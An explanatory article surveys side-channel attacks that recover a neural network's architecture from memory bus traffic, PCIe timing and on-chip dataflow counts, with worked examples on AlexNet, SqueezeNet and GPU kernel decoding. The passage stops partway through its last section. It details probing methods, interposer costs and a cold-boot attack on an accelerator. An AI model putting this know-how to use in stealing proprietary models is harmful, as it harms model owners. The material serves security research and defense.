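# How memory traffic and bus snooping reveal the architecture of a neural network

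## What memory traffic shows to someone watching the wires

A chip that runs a neural network constantly moves numbers to and from memory, and often to and from a host computer. An attacker who can watch the wires that carry this traffic can record which memory addresses the chip reads and writes, and when. From this record, the attacker may be able to infer how many layers the network has, how large they are and how they connect.

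Researchers class this as a side-channel attack. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses "side channel" to mean any observable effect of running a model that reveals more than its intended inputs and outputs do. Power consumption and radio emissions are other examples. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that memory traffic can expose the structure of a network running on an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, even when the chip encrypts its data. Later researchers applied the approach to graphics processors (GPUs) and to the link between a GPU and its host.

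A network's architecture and its weights are both worth stealing. The architecture is the set of layers, with their types, sizes and connections, and the weights are the numerical values that training produces. An attacker can usually learn the architecture from memory traffic much more easily than the weights.

### Layers, weights and feature maps

A neural network is a series of calculations called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, combines it with the layer's weights, if it has any, and outputs another array. In an image classifier, the first array is the picture. A 32-by-32-pixel color picture is a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. The arrays that pass from one layer to the next are called feature maps. A feature map has a width, a height and a depth, which is its number of channels. Each channel shows how strongly some pattern appears at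 each position.

Many image classifiers use convolutional layers. The weights of such a layer form filters, small blocks perhaps three values wide and three high, and as deep as the incoming feature map. The chip places a filter over one corner of the map, multiplies each weight by the number under it and adds up the products to get one output value. It then moves the filter by a distance called the stride and repeats the calculation. Padding is a border of zeros around the map, which lets the filter reach the edges. Every filter produces one channel of output, so a layer with 16 filters produces 16 channels.

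These settings determine how much data the layer handles. On the 32-by-32 color picture, a 3-by-3 filter has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and 16 filters have 432. With a border one pixel wide and a stride of one, each filter fits in 32 positions across and 32 down, so the output has 32 × 32 × 16 = 16,384 values. A stride of two would leave 16 positions in each direction and a quarter as many values. Someone who knows the totals can work out the settings from equations that relate the sizes of neighboring layers.

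A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output values, so a layer with 8,192 inputs and ten outputs needs 81,920 weights. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) covers these two types and five more. Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarizing small neighborhoods. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and batch normalization rescales values; neither changes the size of the map. Many networks have branches, which addition and concatenation merge.

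### Why the numbers leave the chip

Storage on a processor chip is fast but small. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on accelerators and defenses against them, note that a network's weights and intermediate arrays need more room than the chip has. Off-chip memory, normally DRAM, holds the rest. A feature map of 224 by 224 positions with 64 channels contains about 3.2 million values, or 6.4 megabytes at two bytes each. An accelerator with one megabyte of on-chip storage has to write that map to off-chip memory in pieces and read them back when the next layer needs them. It also reads the weights from off-chip memory, and does not change them while the network is in use.

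When the chip writes to a range of addresses and soon afterwards reads from the same range, this read-after-write dependency shows that one layer feeds another. The table gives an invented memory trace, a time-ordered record of reads and writes, for a three-layer network. For simplicity, each value occupies one address. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava, makes the same assumption.

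| Step | Direction | Address range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | 0–3,071 |
| 2 | read | 100,000–100,431 |
| 3 | write | 3,072–19,455 |
| | **boundary: layer 1 ends, layer 2 begins** | |
| 4 | read | 3,072–19,455 |
| 5 | read | 100,432–105,039 |
| 6 | write | 19,456–27,647 |
| | **boundary: layer 2 ends, layer 3 begins** | |
| 7 | read | 19,456–27,647 |
| 8 | read | 105,040–186,959 |
| 9 | write | 27,648–27,657 |

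The first boundary is where step 4 starts reading what step 3 wrote, and the second is where step 7 starts reading what step 6 wrote. Steps 2, 5 and 8 read addresses that the chip never writes, as expected for weights. Step 1 does too, but an observer who supplied the picture can recognize it by its 3,072 values. The last write is ten values long, which suggests a classifier with ten possible answers.

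The traffic volumes greatly narrow the possible layer sizes but do not determine them. The 16,384 values written in step 3 could form a 32 by 32 map with 16 channels or a 64 by 64 map with four. The 432 weights of step 2 and the sizes in the next layer rule out many alternatives.

Real traces are messier because an accelerator mixes its reads and writes together and memory moves data in blocks instead of single values. If a shortcut skips a layer, the accelerator reads a feature map it wrote several steps earlier, which complicates the trace but also reveals the shortcut. Work that the chip finishes internally doesn't appear in the trace. Liu and colleagues treat pooling as part of the convolution before it because the processor writes the map to memory only after pooling, so the map's earlier size never appears on the wires.

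Caches hide more from someone watching the memory bus. A cache is on-chip storage for recently used data, and a processor sends a request to DRAM only when the cache lacks what it needs or has to write something back. Hu, Liang and colleagues point out in *DeepSniffer* that the 2018 attack relies on every feature map and weight crossing the memory bus, which doesn't happen on CPUs and GPUs. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) instead looks for clues in how an accelerator reuses data.

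### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

An attacker who can read the contents of memory has little need for this reasoning. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) warn that snooping on the unencrypted memory bus of a deep-learning accelerator reveals the entire model, including its weights. An attacker can sometimes also read the data after the power goes off, because DRAM keeps its contents for a short time, and for longer when it is cold. Lee, Ashok and colleagues describe a "cold-boot" attack of this kind on a commercial accelerator, in which researchers chilled the host processor's memory, read what remained, corrected the errors and reconstructed a working network.

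Memory encryption is the remedy for both. The chip encrypts each block before sending it out and decrypts it on return, so a probe on the data wires picks up only scrambled values. Zuo and colleagues found that the encryption schemes used on ordinary processors slow accelerators down considerably.

Addresses stay readable even when the data is encrypted, because a DRAM module has no decryption key. To store or return data, it must receive a usable location and a command to read or write. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that standard DRAM interfaces offer no way to encrypt addresses. Adding one would require decryption circuits in the memory itself, which can be expensive. Encryption also leaves the amount of data roughly unchanged, apart from some extra bytes for detecting tampering, and does not change the order in which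 layers run. An observer can therefore still see the address, direction, volume and time of each transfer.

Replacing each address with a fixed code name would not help much. In the invented trace, the observer could no longer see that addresses 3,072 to 19,455 are consecutive. They could still find the volume by counting 16,384 different code names in the writes, and the boundary by noticing when the same names appear in the reads.

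*DeepSniffer* can reconstruct networks whose layers form a simple chain using only the run times and the volumes of data read and written, and with the addresses as well it can handle networks that branch. Even less information may be enough for a partial result. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) starts from a record of how busy the memory bus is from moment to moment. One program finds the layer boundaries in that record, and another estimates the dimensions of each layer. Because this attack uses neither the contents nor the addresses, hiding addresses would remove the best evidence but still leave some.

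Neural networks are unusually regular targets. In their survey, Lee, Ashok and colleagues observe that accelerators generally follow a schedule set in advance, with no branching on the data. This leaves an attacker no fine timing differences between individual multiplications to exploit, but it makes the coarse pattern of memory traffic clean and repeatable. They add that a network contains far more secret values than a 128- or 256-bit cryptographic key, and that many attackers target the architecture because recovering every weight is impractical.

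A network that processes every value touches the same addresses whatever picture it receives, so its access pattern depends on the architecture and carries almost no information about the picture or the weights. In an ordinary program, the addresses can depend on the data. Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the address wires of an Intel processor that kept its data encrypted. They recovered sensitive data from a spell checker and from a program that stores frequently used records, because different words and records led the programs to different addresses.

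Some chips lose that protection through zero skipping. They save work by not storing or not computing zero values, so their traffic varies with the data. Some language model systems now use a related shortcut, loading certain weights only when the corresponding parts of the model become active. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attack on these systems. The choice of weights depends on the text, so an attacker who sees which weights are loaded can recover the tokens, the small pieces of text that the model was processing.

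### Where the traffic runs

The easiest traffic to reach runs to memory modules in sockets, which desktop computers and servers usually use for their main memory. An attacker can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between the module and its socket and copy the signals. Lee, Jung and colleagues did this with DDR4, then a common type of module. They calculated that recording the address wires of one such module produces about 4.5 gigabytes a second, compared with about 18 for the data. A recorder with 64 gigabytes of storage therefore fills up with addresses in about 14 seconds. Commercial analyzers cost $6,500 a month or more to rent, and one sold for $170,000. Boards for other kinds of attack have become far cheaper. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes one that costs under $200 and discards writes on their way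 to a server's memory.

Graphics memory (GDDR) is soldered to the same board as the GPU. There is no socket for an interposer device, so the attacker has to probe the connections on the board. This traffic reveals more than the host's memory traffic because the GPU keeps the network's weights in graphics memory and writes and rereads feature maps there. Hu and colleagues take the address, direction and time of each request from the graphics memory bus. They consider addresses much easier to capture than data on GDDR5, the version in their test system, because the address wires run at a lower frequency.

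High-bandwidth memory (HBM) carries the same kind of traffic, but it sits in the same package as the processor, so the usual probes have no exposed bus to attach to. Lee, Ashok and colleagues report that some designers of secure GPUs assume HBM is as trustworthy as the chip itself because the package is hard to probe.

PCIe, the link that joins a processor to a plug-in device such as a GPU, carries different information from the memory bus. *Hermes Attack* (2020) describes how a program written with a tool such as PyTorch calls the GPU maker's software, which turns the calls into commands that a driver sends across PCIe. Weights and inputs also cross PCIe to reach the GPU's memory, and results come back over it, but feature maps that stay in the GPU's memory never cross it. Someone watching PCIe can see when each kernel (a single program launched on the GPU) starts and finishes, and how much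 data the host copies. An observer of both links can use PCIe timing to divide the run into kernels, and memory bus traffic to see what each kernel read and wrote.

### The attacker that researchers assume

Liu and colleagues describe the standard situation, in which a model's owner wants customers to run it on their own processors without learning its structure. The attacker is a customer who is curious but unwilling to disturb the device's normal operation. The attacker cannot see inside the processor, but can see the address, direction and time of every off-chip access, and knows the network's inputs and outputs.

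Hu and colleagues assume no prior knowledge of the network and recover its architecture only by observing the traffic. Other goals require the attacker to choose the inputs. The 2018 work includes a second attack that extracts information about weights from a chip that skips zeros. In that attack, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the input and watches for an output value to change from zero to nonzero. An owner can run a device thousands of times without anyone noticing, so this search is realistic on a product at home but less so on someone else's server.

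Physical access is the most demanding assumption, which is why researchers first worried about devices in customers' hands. *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (2018) gave hardware in the field as a reason to expect theft, since the models inside often come from costly or private data. *Hermes Attack* lists self-driving vehicles, surveillance equipment and smart household devices. The buyer of such a product can open it in private. Hu and colleagues add that every unit of a product may run the same network, so opening one device can help an attacker against all the others, which they call "hack-one, attack-all-others".

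A data center is harder to enter, but its staff already have access. Lee, Jung and colleagues list employees of cloud companies and administrators at other institutions as possible attackers. Their method doesn't work over a network, so remote attackers rely on other signs, such as the state of a cache they share with the victim.

The assumed attacker has changed little since 2018. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) still treats the accelerator as trusted and everything connected to it, including the memory and the buses, as untrusted. Research has been slower to cover newer kinds of network. In *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) give only one worked example of reading a network from its memory accesses, the 2018 attack on convolutional networks. They describe transformers, the design behind current language models,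 as largely unexplored in side-channel research. *SparSEEty* has since shown that access patterns can leak from language models too, although its attack recovers the text and not the architecture.

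## Recovering an image classifier from an encrypted accelerator

Research on this kind of theft largely began with a 2018 experiment by Hua, Zhang and Suh, who attacked two image classifiers, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, on an accelerator whose off-chip data the attacker could not read. The attacker first divides the memory trace into layers and measures how much data each layer handles, then uses equations to turn those measurements into a list of possible architectures. Finally, the attacker trains the candidates to see which ones classify images well. For AlexNet, the list had 24 candidates, including the real architecture.

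### Measuring each layer

A layer ends when the chip starts to read back what that layer just wrote. Liu and colleagues, who later repeated the attack on simulated traces, look for the first such read and note its clock cycle. They then count the addresses the chip wrote before then, which gives the size of the layer's output. The time from the end of one layer to the end of the next is the second layer's run time.

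Apart from the input image, the addresses that the chip reads but never writes hold the weights, so the length of a block of these addresses gives the number of weights. The attacker has to count distinct addresses rather than reads, because a chip that processes a layer in pieces may fetch the same weights several times.

A bypass connection carries a feature map past one or more layers. Where the connection ends, the chip reads the old map and the newest one, adds them value by value and writes the sum. Hua and colleagues expected an accelerator to treat this addition as a separate layer, as the software packages Caffe and TensorFlow did. The addresses of the two maps then show where the bypass begins and ends.

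### From sizes to settings

The attacker now has three numbers for each layer, plus a run time, and wants the layer's settings. For a convolutional layer with square maps and filters, let the input have width w and depth d, and the output width w′ and depth d′. The filters are f values wide and move with stride s, and the border has p zeros on each side. The three counts are then:

- values in the input = w² × d
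- values in the output = w′² × d′
- weights = f² × d × d′

The weight equation holds because the layer has d′ filters, each as deep as the input.

Two more equations connect the widths. The number of positions that the filter can take across the map is

- n = (w − f + 2p) / s + 1

with the division rounded down. Without pooling, the output width w′ equals n. With pooling, a window of width g moves across the n-wide map with stride t, and the chip stores one value for each position of the window:

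- w′ = (n − g) / t + 1

Pooling can have padding too, but it is zero in every AlexNet candidate.

The input size is known from the previous layer, but there are still more unknowns than equations, so algebra alone would give infinitely many solutions. However, the settings must be whole numbers within sensible limits, which leaves few possible combinations. Liu and colleagues require the stride to be no larger than the filter, because a larger stride would skip parts of the map. The padding must also be narrower than the filter, and the filter can span at most half the map.

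Fully connected layers are much easier, because the attacker can read the numbers of inputs, outputs and weights directly from the trace.

Run time supplies one further equation. A convolutional layer uses each weight once at every position of the filter, so

- multiplications = n² × weights

The attacker already knows the number of weights. If run time is proportional to the number of multiplications, the attacker can use both to estimate n, the width of the map before pooling. This estimate is useful because the unpooled map never reaches off-chip memory. Mohammadi and colleagues describe this step as a filter for implausible layers.

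The weakest part of the method is the assumption that a layer's run time is proportional to its arithmetic. Liu and colleagues remark that memory accesses, not arithmetic, mostly limit the speed of neural networks in hardware. Where that is true, a layer's run time mainly reflects how much data it moved, which the attacker already knew. Their version of the attack has no run-time equation but still leaves few candidates. For four small networks with four, five, seven and eight layers, they found 4, 6, 1 and 8 possible architectures, respectively.

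### AlexNet's second layer by hand

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Its second layer illustrates what the equations can and cannot determine. The attacker knows from solving the first layer that the second layer's input is 27 by 27 with 96 channels. The trace shows that this layer has 614,400 weights and 43,264 output values.

Dividing the weights by the input depth of 96 gives f² × d′ = 6,400. Since 6,400 is 80², the filter width must divide 80. There are ten possibilities, from 6,400 filters of 1 by 1 to a single filter of 80 by 80.

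The output size removes most of them. Dividing the output equation by the previous result cancels the number of filters:

- w′² / f² = 43,264 / 6,400 = 6.76, so w′ = 2.6 × f

The output width is a whole number only if the filter width f is a multiple of five, which leaves 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. A filter can be at most half as wide as the 27-wide map, so only 5 and 10 remain. With 5 by 5 filters there are 256 channels and the output is 13 wide, while 10 by 10 filters give 64 channels and an output 26 wide.

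The attacker still has to work out how a 27-wide map becomes 13 or 26 wide. In the real AlexNet, the 5 by 5 filter has a stride of one and a padding of two, so its output is also 27 wide. A pooling window three values wide, moving two at a time, then reduces 27 to 13. A stride of two with a padding of one and no pooling would also give 13. Even a rough measurement of run time can distinguish the two, because the real layer performs 27² × 614,400 multiplications, about 448 million, while the unpooled version performs 13² × 614,400, about 104 million.

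The 10 by 10 filter is much harder to rule out. With a stride of one and a padding of four, it fits in 26 positions and needs no pooling.

| | 5 × 5 filters (the real layer) | 10 × 10 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of filters | 256 | 64 |
| Stride and padding | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 |
| Width before pooling | 27 | 26 |
| Pooling | 3 wide, stride 2 | none |
| Output | 13 × 13 × 256 | 26 × 26 × 64 |
| Weights | 614,400 | 614,400 |
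| Values written | 43,264 | 43,264 |
| Multiplications | about 448 million | about 415 million |

The two versions have identical volumes, and their numbers of multiplications differ by only 7%. The attacker could trust such a small gap only if run time followed that number very closely, so Hua and colleagues kept both versions.

The ambiguity comes from the equations. If a designer doubles the width of the filters and uses a quarter as many, the number of weights stays the same. If the output also becomes twice as wide, its total size stays the same too, so even a perfectly precise measurement of volume can't distinguish the two layers. Only the width equations and the run time could exclude one of them, but they don't in this case.

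The next layer doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. AlexNet's third layer produces a 13 by 13 map with 384 channels, using 3 by 3 filters if the input is 13 by 13, or 6 by 6 filters with a stride of two if the input is 26 by 26. Both versions have 884,736 weights and 13 filter positions in each direction, so they perform the same number of multiplications. After the third layer, the two possible networks are the same again.

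### The 24 candidates

The full list for AlexNet has 24 candidates, the product of two options for the first layer, two for the second and third layers together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth. Both options for the first layer have 96 filters of 11 by 11 with a stride of four, and they differ only in padding and in the width of the pooling window.

Hua and colleagues allowed a fairly wide margin on run time. The fifth-layer options range from about 15% fewer multiplications than the real layer to 16% more. Three of these options have 1,024 filters of 3 by 3, which with an input depth of 384 would require about 3.5 million weights, four times as many as AlexNet's real fifth layer. As printed, they don't satisfy the weight equation. This could be a misprint, but if the three don't belong on the list, the count falls from 24 to 12.

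The researchers then trained all 24 networks and measured how often each one's top prediction was correct on held-out images. Accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The original AlexNet ranked fourth, at 57.3%.

So training the candidates doesn't necessarily identify the victim's network. In the attack Liu and colleagues describe, the attacker keeps the most accurate candidate, which here would have been a different network, 1.5 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet. An attacker who only wants a good classifier loses nothing, and Liu and colleagues likewise note that the attacker can get a substantially accurate one without an exact copy. Someone who needs the victim's own architecture, perhaps to design inputs that fool it, is still left with several strong candidates.

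This attack doesn't recover the weights, so the attacker also needs suitable data to train a copy of the network. Such data is easy to find for a network that sorts everyday photographs, but may be difficult to find for one built on private medical images.

Other side-channel attacks on architecture also produce a list of candidates. Mohammadi and colleagues summarize one called Cache Telepathy, in which the attacker runs a program on the same processor as the victim and watches their shared cache. It reduced the number of possible architectures for the classifier VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16, and for the much deeper ResNet-50 to 512.

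### SqueezeNet and the problem of depth

If every layer had two or more solutions, the list of candidate architectures would at least double with each layer, and depth alone would protect a network. SqueezeNet was a test of this. It is about as accurate as AlexNet with a fiftieth of the weights, and its layers don't form a simple chain.

The network has two ordinary convolutional layers and eight blocks called fire modules. In each module, a layer of 1 by 1 filters reduces the number of channels. Two more convolutional layers then each process the result, and the network joins their outputs into one deeper map. In the trace, the chip reads the same small map twice with different weights, writes two outputs, and later reads both as one input. The version that Hua and colleagues attacked also has three bypass connections between modules, which they expected to find from the read-after-write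 dependencies.

The first convolutional layer had nine possible configurations, the fire modules twelve and the last convolutional layer two. Training every combination would have taken too much computation. Hua and colleagues then assumed that all eight fire modules have the same structure. Under that assumption, only one module configuration fits everywhere, and only one last layer fits after it. Only the first layer remained uncertain, which left nine candidate networks.

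This is a reasonable guess about most large networks, because designers usually repeat one block many times, but the trace does not prove it. If a network's blocks all differ, as can happen when a program searches for the best design, the attacker would have a longer list of possible architectures.

Testing all nine networks takes well under half as much training as the original SqueezeNet needed. The original was trained for about 70 epochs, or passes through all the training pictures. Hua and colleagues trained each candidate for only three epochs, 27 in total, and the accuracies already differed significantly. An attacker can drop the weakest candidates at that point and train only the best ones further. Early results don't always predict the final order, so this works better for discarding bad candidates than for choosing between good ones.

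### How the researchers obtained the trace

*AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, reports that Hua and colleagues built their own accelerator with Vivado HLS, a tool that turns program code into a circuit design. They recorded the memory accesses with a hardware Trojan (extra circuitry hidden in a chip) that they had added themselves, rather than by attaching a probe to a commercial product.

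A circuit inside the accelerator can record every access at the exact clock cycle, with no noise or gaps. The same addresses cross the wires to off-chip memory, so an outside probe could in principle collect the same information. The probe would have to record accesses as fast as the bus carries them and separate the accelerator's traffic from anything else using the memory. The experiment is strong evidence that the traffic reveals the architecture, but weaker evidence that the buyer of a device could capture that traffic.

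The accelerator was also simpler than many products. It was the researchers' own design, not one in public use, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation. Gupta's team attacked NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design that Nvidia includes in some of its small computers. They used power consumption and timing instead of memory accesses, and recovered the settings of LeNet, a small network for reading digits, with more than 95% accuracy.

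GPUs pose another problem besides their caches, because their software can run one layer as several programs. Hu and colleagues used methods from speech recognition to deal with this.

### Looking inside a dataflow accelerator

Hansika Weerasena and Prabhat Mishra of the University of Florida tried to reduce the list to a single answer. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) presents their attack, which uses traffic inside the chip as well as traffic to off-chip memory. They extended the attack in 2024.

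A dataflow accelerator contains rows of small processing units that can pass values directly to their neighbors. An on-chip store called the global buffer supplies them with data. In a weight-stationary design, each unit keeps a weight until it has finished every calculation that needs it, while in an output-stationary design, each unit keeps the running total for one output value. Both designs save energy by reducing memory accesses and produce a regular pattern of reads that depends on the shape of the filter.

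The attacker counts how many weights, inputs and outputs move between the global buffer and the processing units. Totals for the whole layer are enough for some of the equations. For the rest, the attacker needs a count for each clock cycle, but only for a short stretch at the start of the layer.

Weerasena and Mishra work through the same AlexNet layer on a weight-stationary chip with four rows of 12 units. The 614,400 weights again mean that f² × d′ = 6,400. This time the first clock cycles do most of the work:

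- In the first cycle, the chip loads 40 weights, ten into each row of units. It places only complete rows of a filter there. Ten weights could be two filter rows of five or one of ten, but 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 filters don't fit.
- In the second cycle, each unit passes its input value along and only two new values arrive. For a 5 by 5 filter, with two filter rows loaded, this means a stride of one. For a 10 by 10 filter it means a stride of two. For a 2 by 2 filter the stride would be a fraction, which is impossible.
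- The pattern of reads repeats after 27 positions, so the output is 27 wide before pooling. A 5 by 5 filter with a stride of one then needs a padding of two. A 10 by 10 filter with a stride of two would need a padding of 17.5, and all the larger filters need fractions as well.

The only remaining candidate is the 5 by 5 layer with 256 filters. It should produce 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 values before pooling, which matches the number of finished outputs the attacker counted. The detailed part of the recording covers 27 clock cycles out of more than 11 million.

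The improvement over the 2018 attack comes mainly from knowing the width before pooling. Hua and colleagues could only estimate it from run time, and the run times for a 10 by 10 filter with 26 positions and a 5 by 5 filter with 27 were too close to distinguish. On-chip traffic gives the width directly. It also reveals the pooling, because the units send 186,624 values to the global buffer and only 43,264 go on to off-chip memory.

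The output-stationary version uses different clues. For AlexNet's first layer, the chip reads 363 weights before it completes the first output value. The input has three channels, so f² = 363/3 = 121 and the filter is 11 wide. The first two weight addresses the chip reads are four apart, which on this design equals the stride. Weerasena and Mishra then try every padding from zero to ten. Only zero gives a whole number of filters, 96, which matches the real network.

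Weerasena and Mishra recovered LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-16 in the first version of the work. In the second, they added YOLOv2, a network that locates objects in pictures. They tried 64 layers on six accelerator configurations, and the attack produced a single structure for each of the 384 combinations. Most of this evidence comes from a simulator. They also ran the attack on a small FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, after building the snooping logic into the design.

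This precision requires much deeper access. Hua and colleagues watched only what went in and out of the accelerator, while Weerasena and Mishra need access to the connections inside it. They suggest using microscopic probes on an opened chip, a hardware Trojan, or compromised firmware that reads the chip's performance counters. Their attacker must also know how many processing units the chip has and how it assigns work to them, although manufacturers and open-source projects often publish this. The method doesn't apply directly to SqueezeNet, which the less precise attack from 2018 could handle.

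### Transformers

Published tests of these equations have almost all used convolutional networks. Parts of the method should carry over to transformers, because most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that work like fully connected layers. An observer who knew the number of tokens in the text could divide the size of a feature map by that number to get its width, then use the weight count to get the width of the next one. The number of attention heads, the parallel parts into which a transformer divides its comparison of tokens, would be harder to find, because in the standard design eight heads have the same number of weights as 16 heads half as wide.

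Recent attacks have used other signals to recover the architecture of transformers. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues infer a transformer's settings from the power consumption and temperature of an Nvidia GPU. They report more than 89% accuracy even with other programs running on the same GPU. Another attack, published in July 2026, uses only the time a language model takes to produce each token to estimate the number of layers, their width and the number of attention heads. Like the 2018 attack, it returns a list of candidates, and in tests on Meta's Llama models, a nearly correct architecture was among the first ten more than 90% of the time.

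## Reading a GPU's layers as if they were speech

The equations used to recover AlexNet's architecture from a simple accelerator don't work directly on a GPU, because a GPU may run one layer as many separate programs and its caches absorb part of the memory traffic. Hu and colleagues designed *DeepSniffer* for this harder case and described it in a 2019 preprint and a revised 2020 paper. They used methods from speech recognition to train a neural network to recognize the sequence of layers from the GPU's activity. They then estimated how the layers connect and how large they are.

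On well-known image classifiers, the recovered sequences had roughly 2 to 14 errors per hundred layers. However, Hu and colleagues took their measurements from Nvidia's own profiling software, not from a probe on the memory bus.

An attacker could also ignore the hardware, send the victim model many inputs and study its outputs. Hu and colleagues report that an earlier attack of this kind needed 40 days of GPU time to find the architecture of a seven-layer chain network, even though the attacker already knew the number and types of layers.

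### From layers to kernels

A framework such as PyTorch puts a network's layers in order, and Nvidia's cuDNN library supplies the kernels that run them. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues say that one convolutional layer can take more than ten kernels, and that a typical network takes 65 to 1,500. Nothing in the traffic marks where one layer's kernels end and the next layer's begin, so an observer who sees every kernel start and finish still doesn't know how many layers there are.

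cuDNN has seven ways of computing a convolution and chooses among them while the network runs. One uses Fourier transforms, and another, Winograd's method, rearranges the arithmetic so that it needs fewer multiplications. The same layer can therefore produce different kernels with different run times. Hu and colleagues found two different sets of convolution kernels within a single VGG network. This breaks the link between run time and the number of multiplications that the 2018 attack relied on.

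The memory traffic is also harder to interpret. cuDNN tries to keep weights in the cache so that a kernel can reuse them without reading memory again. Some of the data that a kernel only reads comes from cuDNN's temporary workspace, so the observer can't assume that all such data is weights. The GPU translates addresses before they reach the memory chips, and the observer doesn't know the translation.

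A GPU runs a network's layers in a fixed order, and where the network splits into branches, the GPU finishes one branch before starting another. An attacker can therefore run their own networks on the same kind of GPU and learn what memory traffic each type of layer usually produces.

### What the attacker measures

DeepSniffer describes each kernel with five numbers.

| Measurement | Source | What it can show |
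|---|---|---|
| Run time | start and finish messages on PCIe | a convolution usually takes longer than a ReLU on the same map |
| Bytes read | memory bus | a fully connected layer reads many weights |
| Bytes written | memory bus | a fully connected layer writes few values |
| Input-to-output ratio | bytes written by the previous kernel, divided by bytes written by this one | pooling that halves the width and height gives a ratio of 4 |
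| Dependency distance | how many kernels ago the GPU wrote the oldest data that this kernel reads | a large distance suggests a shortcut or branch |

The preprint adds a sixth number, the ratio of bytes read to bytes written.

Many kernels produce similar measurements. ReLU and batch normalization both read a feature map and write one of the same size, and some of the kernels in a convolution resemble them. When Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to identify each kernel in isolation, it was wrong about 30% of the time on average, and more than half the time in deeper networks.

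An attacker can correct many of these mistakes by using the usual order of layers. Designers often follow a convolution with batch normalization, then ReLU and sometimes pooling. A fully connected layer rarely comes straight after a convolution, because both are linear and stacking two linear operations adds little.

### Decoding the sequence

A speech recognizer divides a recording into short frames and estimates which sound each frame contains. It then uses the likelihood of different words and sentences to resolve uncertain estimates. DeepSniffer treats kernels as the frames and layers as the words.

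The main component is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. For each kernel, it gives a probability for each of the seven layer types DeepSniffer covers.

The following example uses invented probabilities and only three types. Suppose that three kernels run one after another, and each is a separate layer. From the measurements alone, the probabilities are:

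| | Convolution | Batch normalization | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Kernel 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Kernel 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Taking the most likely type in each row gives convolution, ReLU, ReLU. Now suppose that in the attacker's training networks, 70% of convolutions lead to batch normalization and 20% to ReLU. Batch normalization leads to ReLU 80% of the time, but a second ReLU follows the first only 5% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities for the kernels by those for the order gives a score for each sequence:

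- convolution, ReLU, ReLU: 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0024
- convolution, batch normalization, ReLU: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.108

The sequence with batch normalization scores about 45 times higher, even though the second kernel looked slightly more like a ReLU.

DeepSniffer's LSTM learns the measurements and the order of kernels together, without a separate table of likely orders, so its probabilities for the second kernel already depend on the first.

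The decoder must also handle layers that use several kernels, just as a speech recognizer must handle sounds that last for many frames. Both use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which merges consecutive repeated labels. For example, five kernels labeled "convolution, convolution, convolution, batch normalization, ReLU" become three layers. CTC also has a blank label, which can separate two convolutions that are different layers.

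Many different labelings of the kernels therefore produce the same list of layers, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Training minimizes the cost

- cost = −log P(L* | X)

where X is the series of kernel measurements, L* is the correct list of layers and P is the total probability of every labeling that produces that list. With natural logarithms, the cost is about 4.6 when P is 0.01 and about 0.7 when P is 0.5. The attacker needs only the correct list of layers for each training network, without marking which kernels belong to which layer.

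The decoder uses beam search, which goes through the kernels in order and keeps only the most promising partial sequences. Trying every labeling would be hopeless, because with seven types of layer and only 65 kernels there are more than 10⁵⁴ possibilities, before counting blanks.

To train the LSTM, Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks and ran them on an Nvidia K40, a GPU from 2013. They built the networks from common blocks of layers, some in a simple chain and others with shortcuts or parallel branches. They chose the number of channels, filter widths and other settings at random. They used 80% of the networks for training and the rest for validation. The LSTM was small, with one hidden layer of 128 cells.

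### Connections and sizes

A list of layers doesn't show where the network branches, so DeepSniffer finds the connections from read-after-write dependencies, as the attack on accelerators does. For each layer, it compares the addresses the layer reads with the addresses each earlier layer wrote. If the two sets overlap, it connects the two layers. If a layer other than the last has no successor, it connects that layer to the next one in the sequence.

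One shared address is enough to reveal a connection, so the attacker can miss much of the trace. The cache also hides less of the traffic that matters most, because by the time an addition layer runs, the GPU has usually pushed the older of its input maps out of the cache. Hu and colleagues found that more than 98% of reads in addition layers, and more than 50% in concatenation layers, missed the cache and went out to memory.

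Some programs reuse the same memory for several feature maps, so two earlier layers may have written to the same address. In that case, the attacker should count only the more recent write.

An attacker can work out the sizes of feature maps from the ReLU layers. A ReLU has no weights and needs to read each value only once. In most networks, more than 98% of its reads missed the cache, so the number of bytes it reads from memory is almost exactly the size of its feature map.

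DeepSniffer then passes that size to the neighboring layers, since each layer's output is the next one's input. At an addition, every incoming branch has the same size as the output, while at a concatenation the branch sizes add up to the output size. Hu and colleagues note in the preprint that the amounts of data copied over PCIe also give the size of the first input and the final output.

The estimates for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, were very close. The table compares one estimate from each part of the network with the standard size for a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

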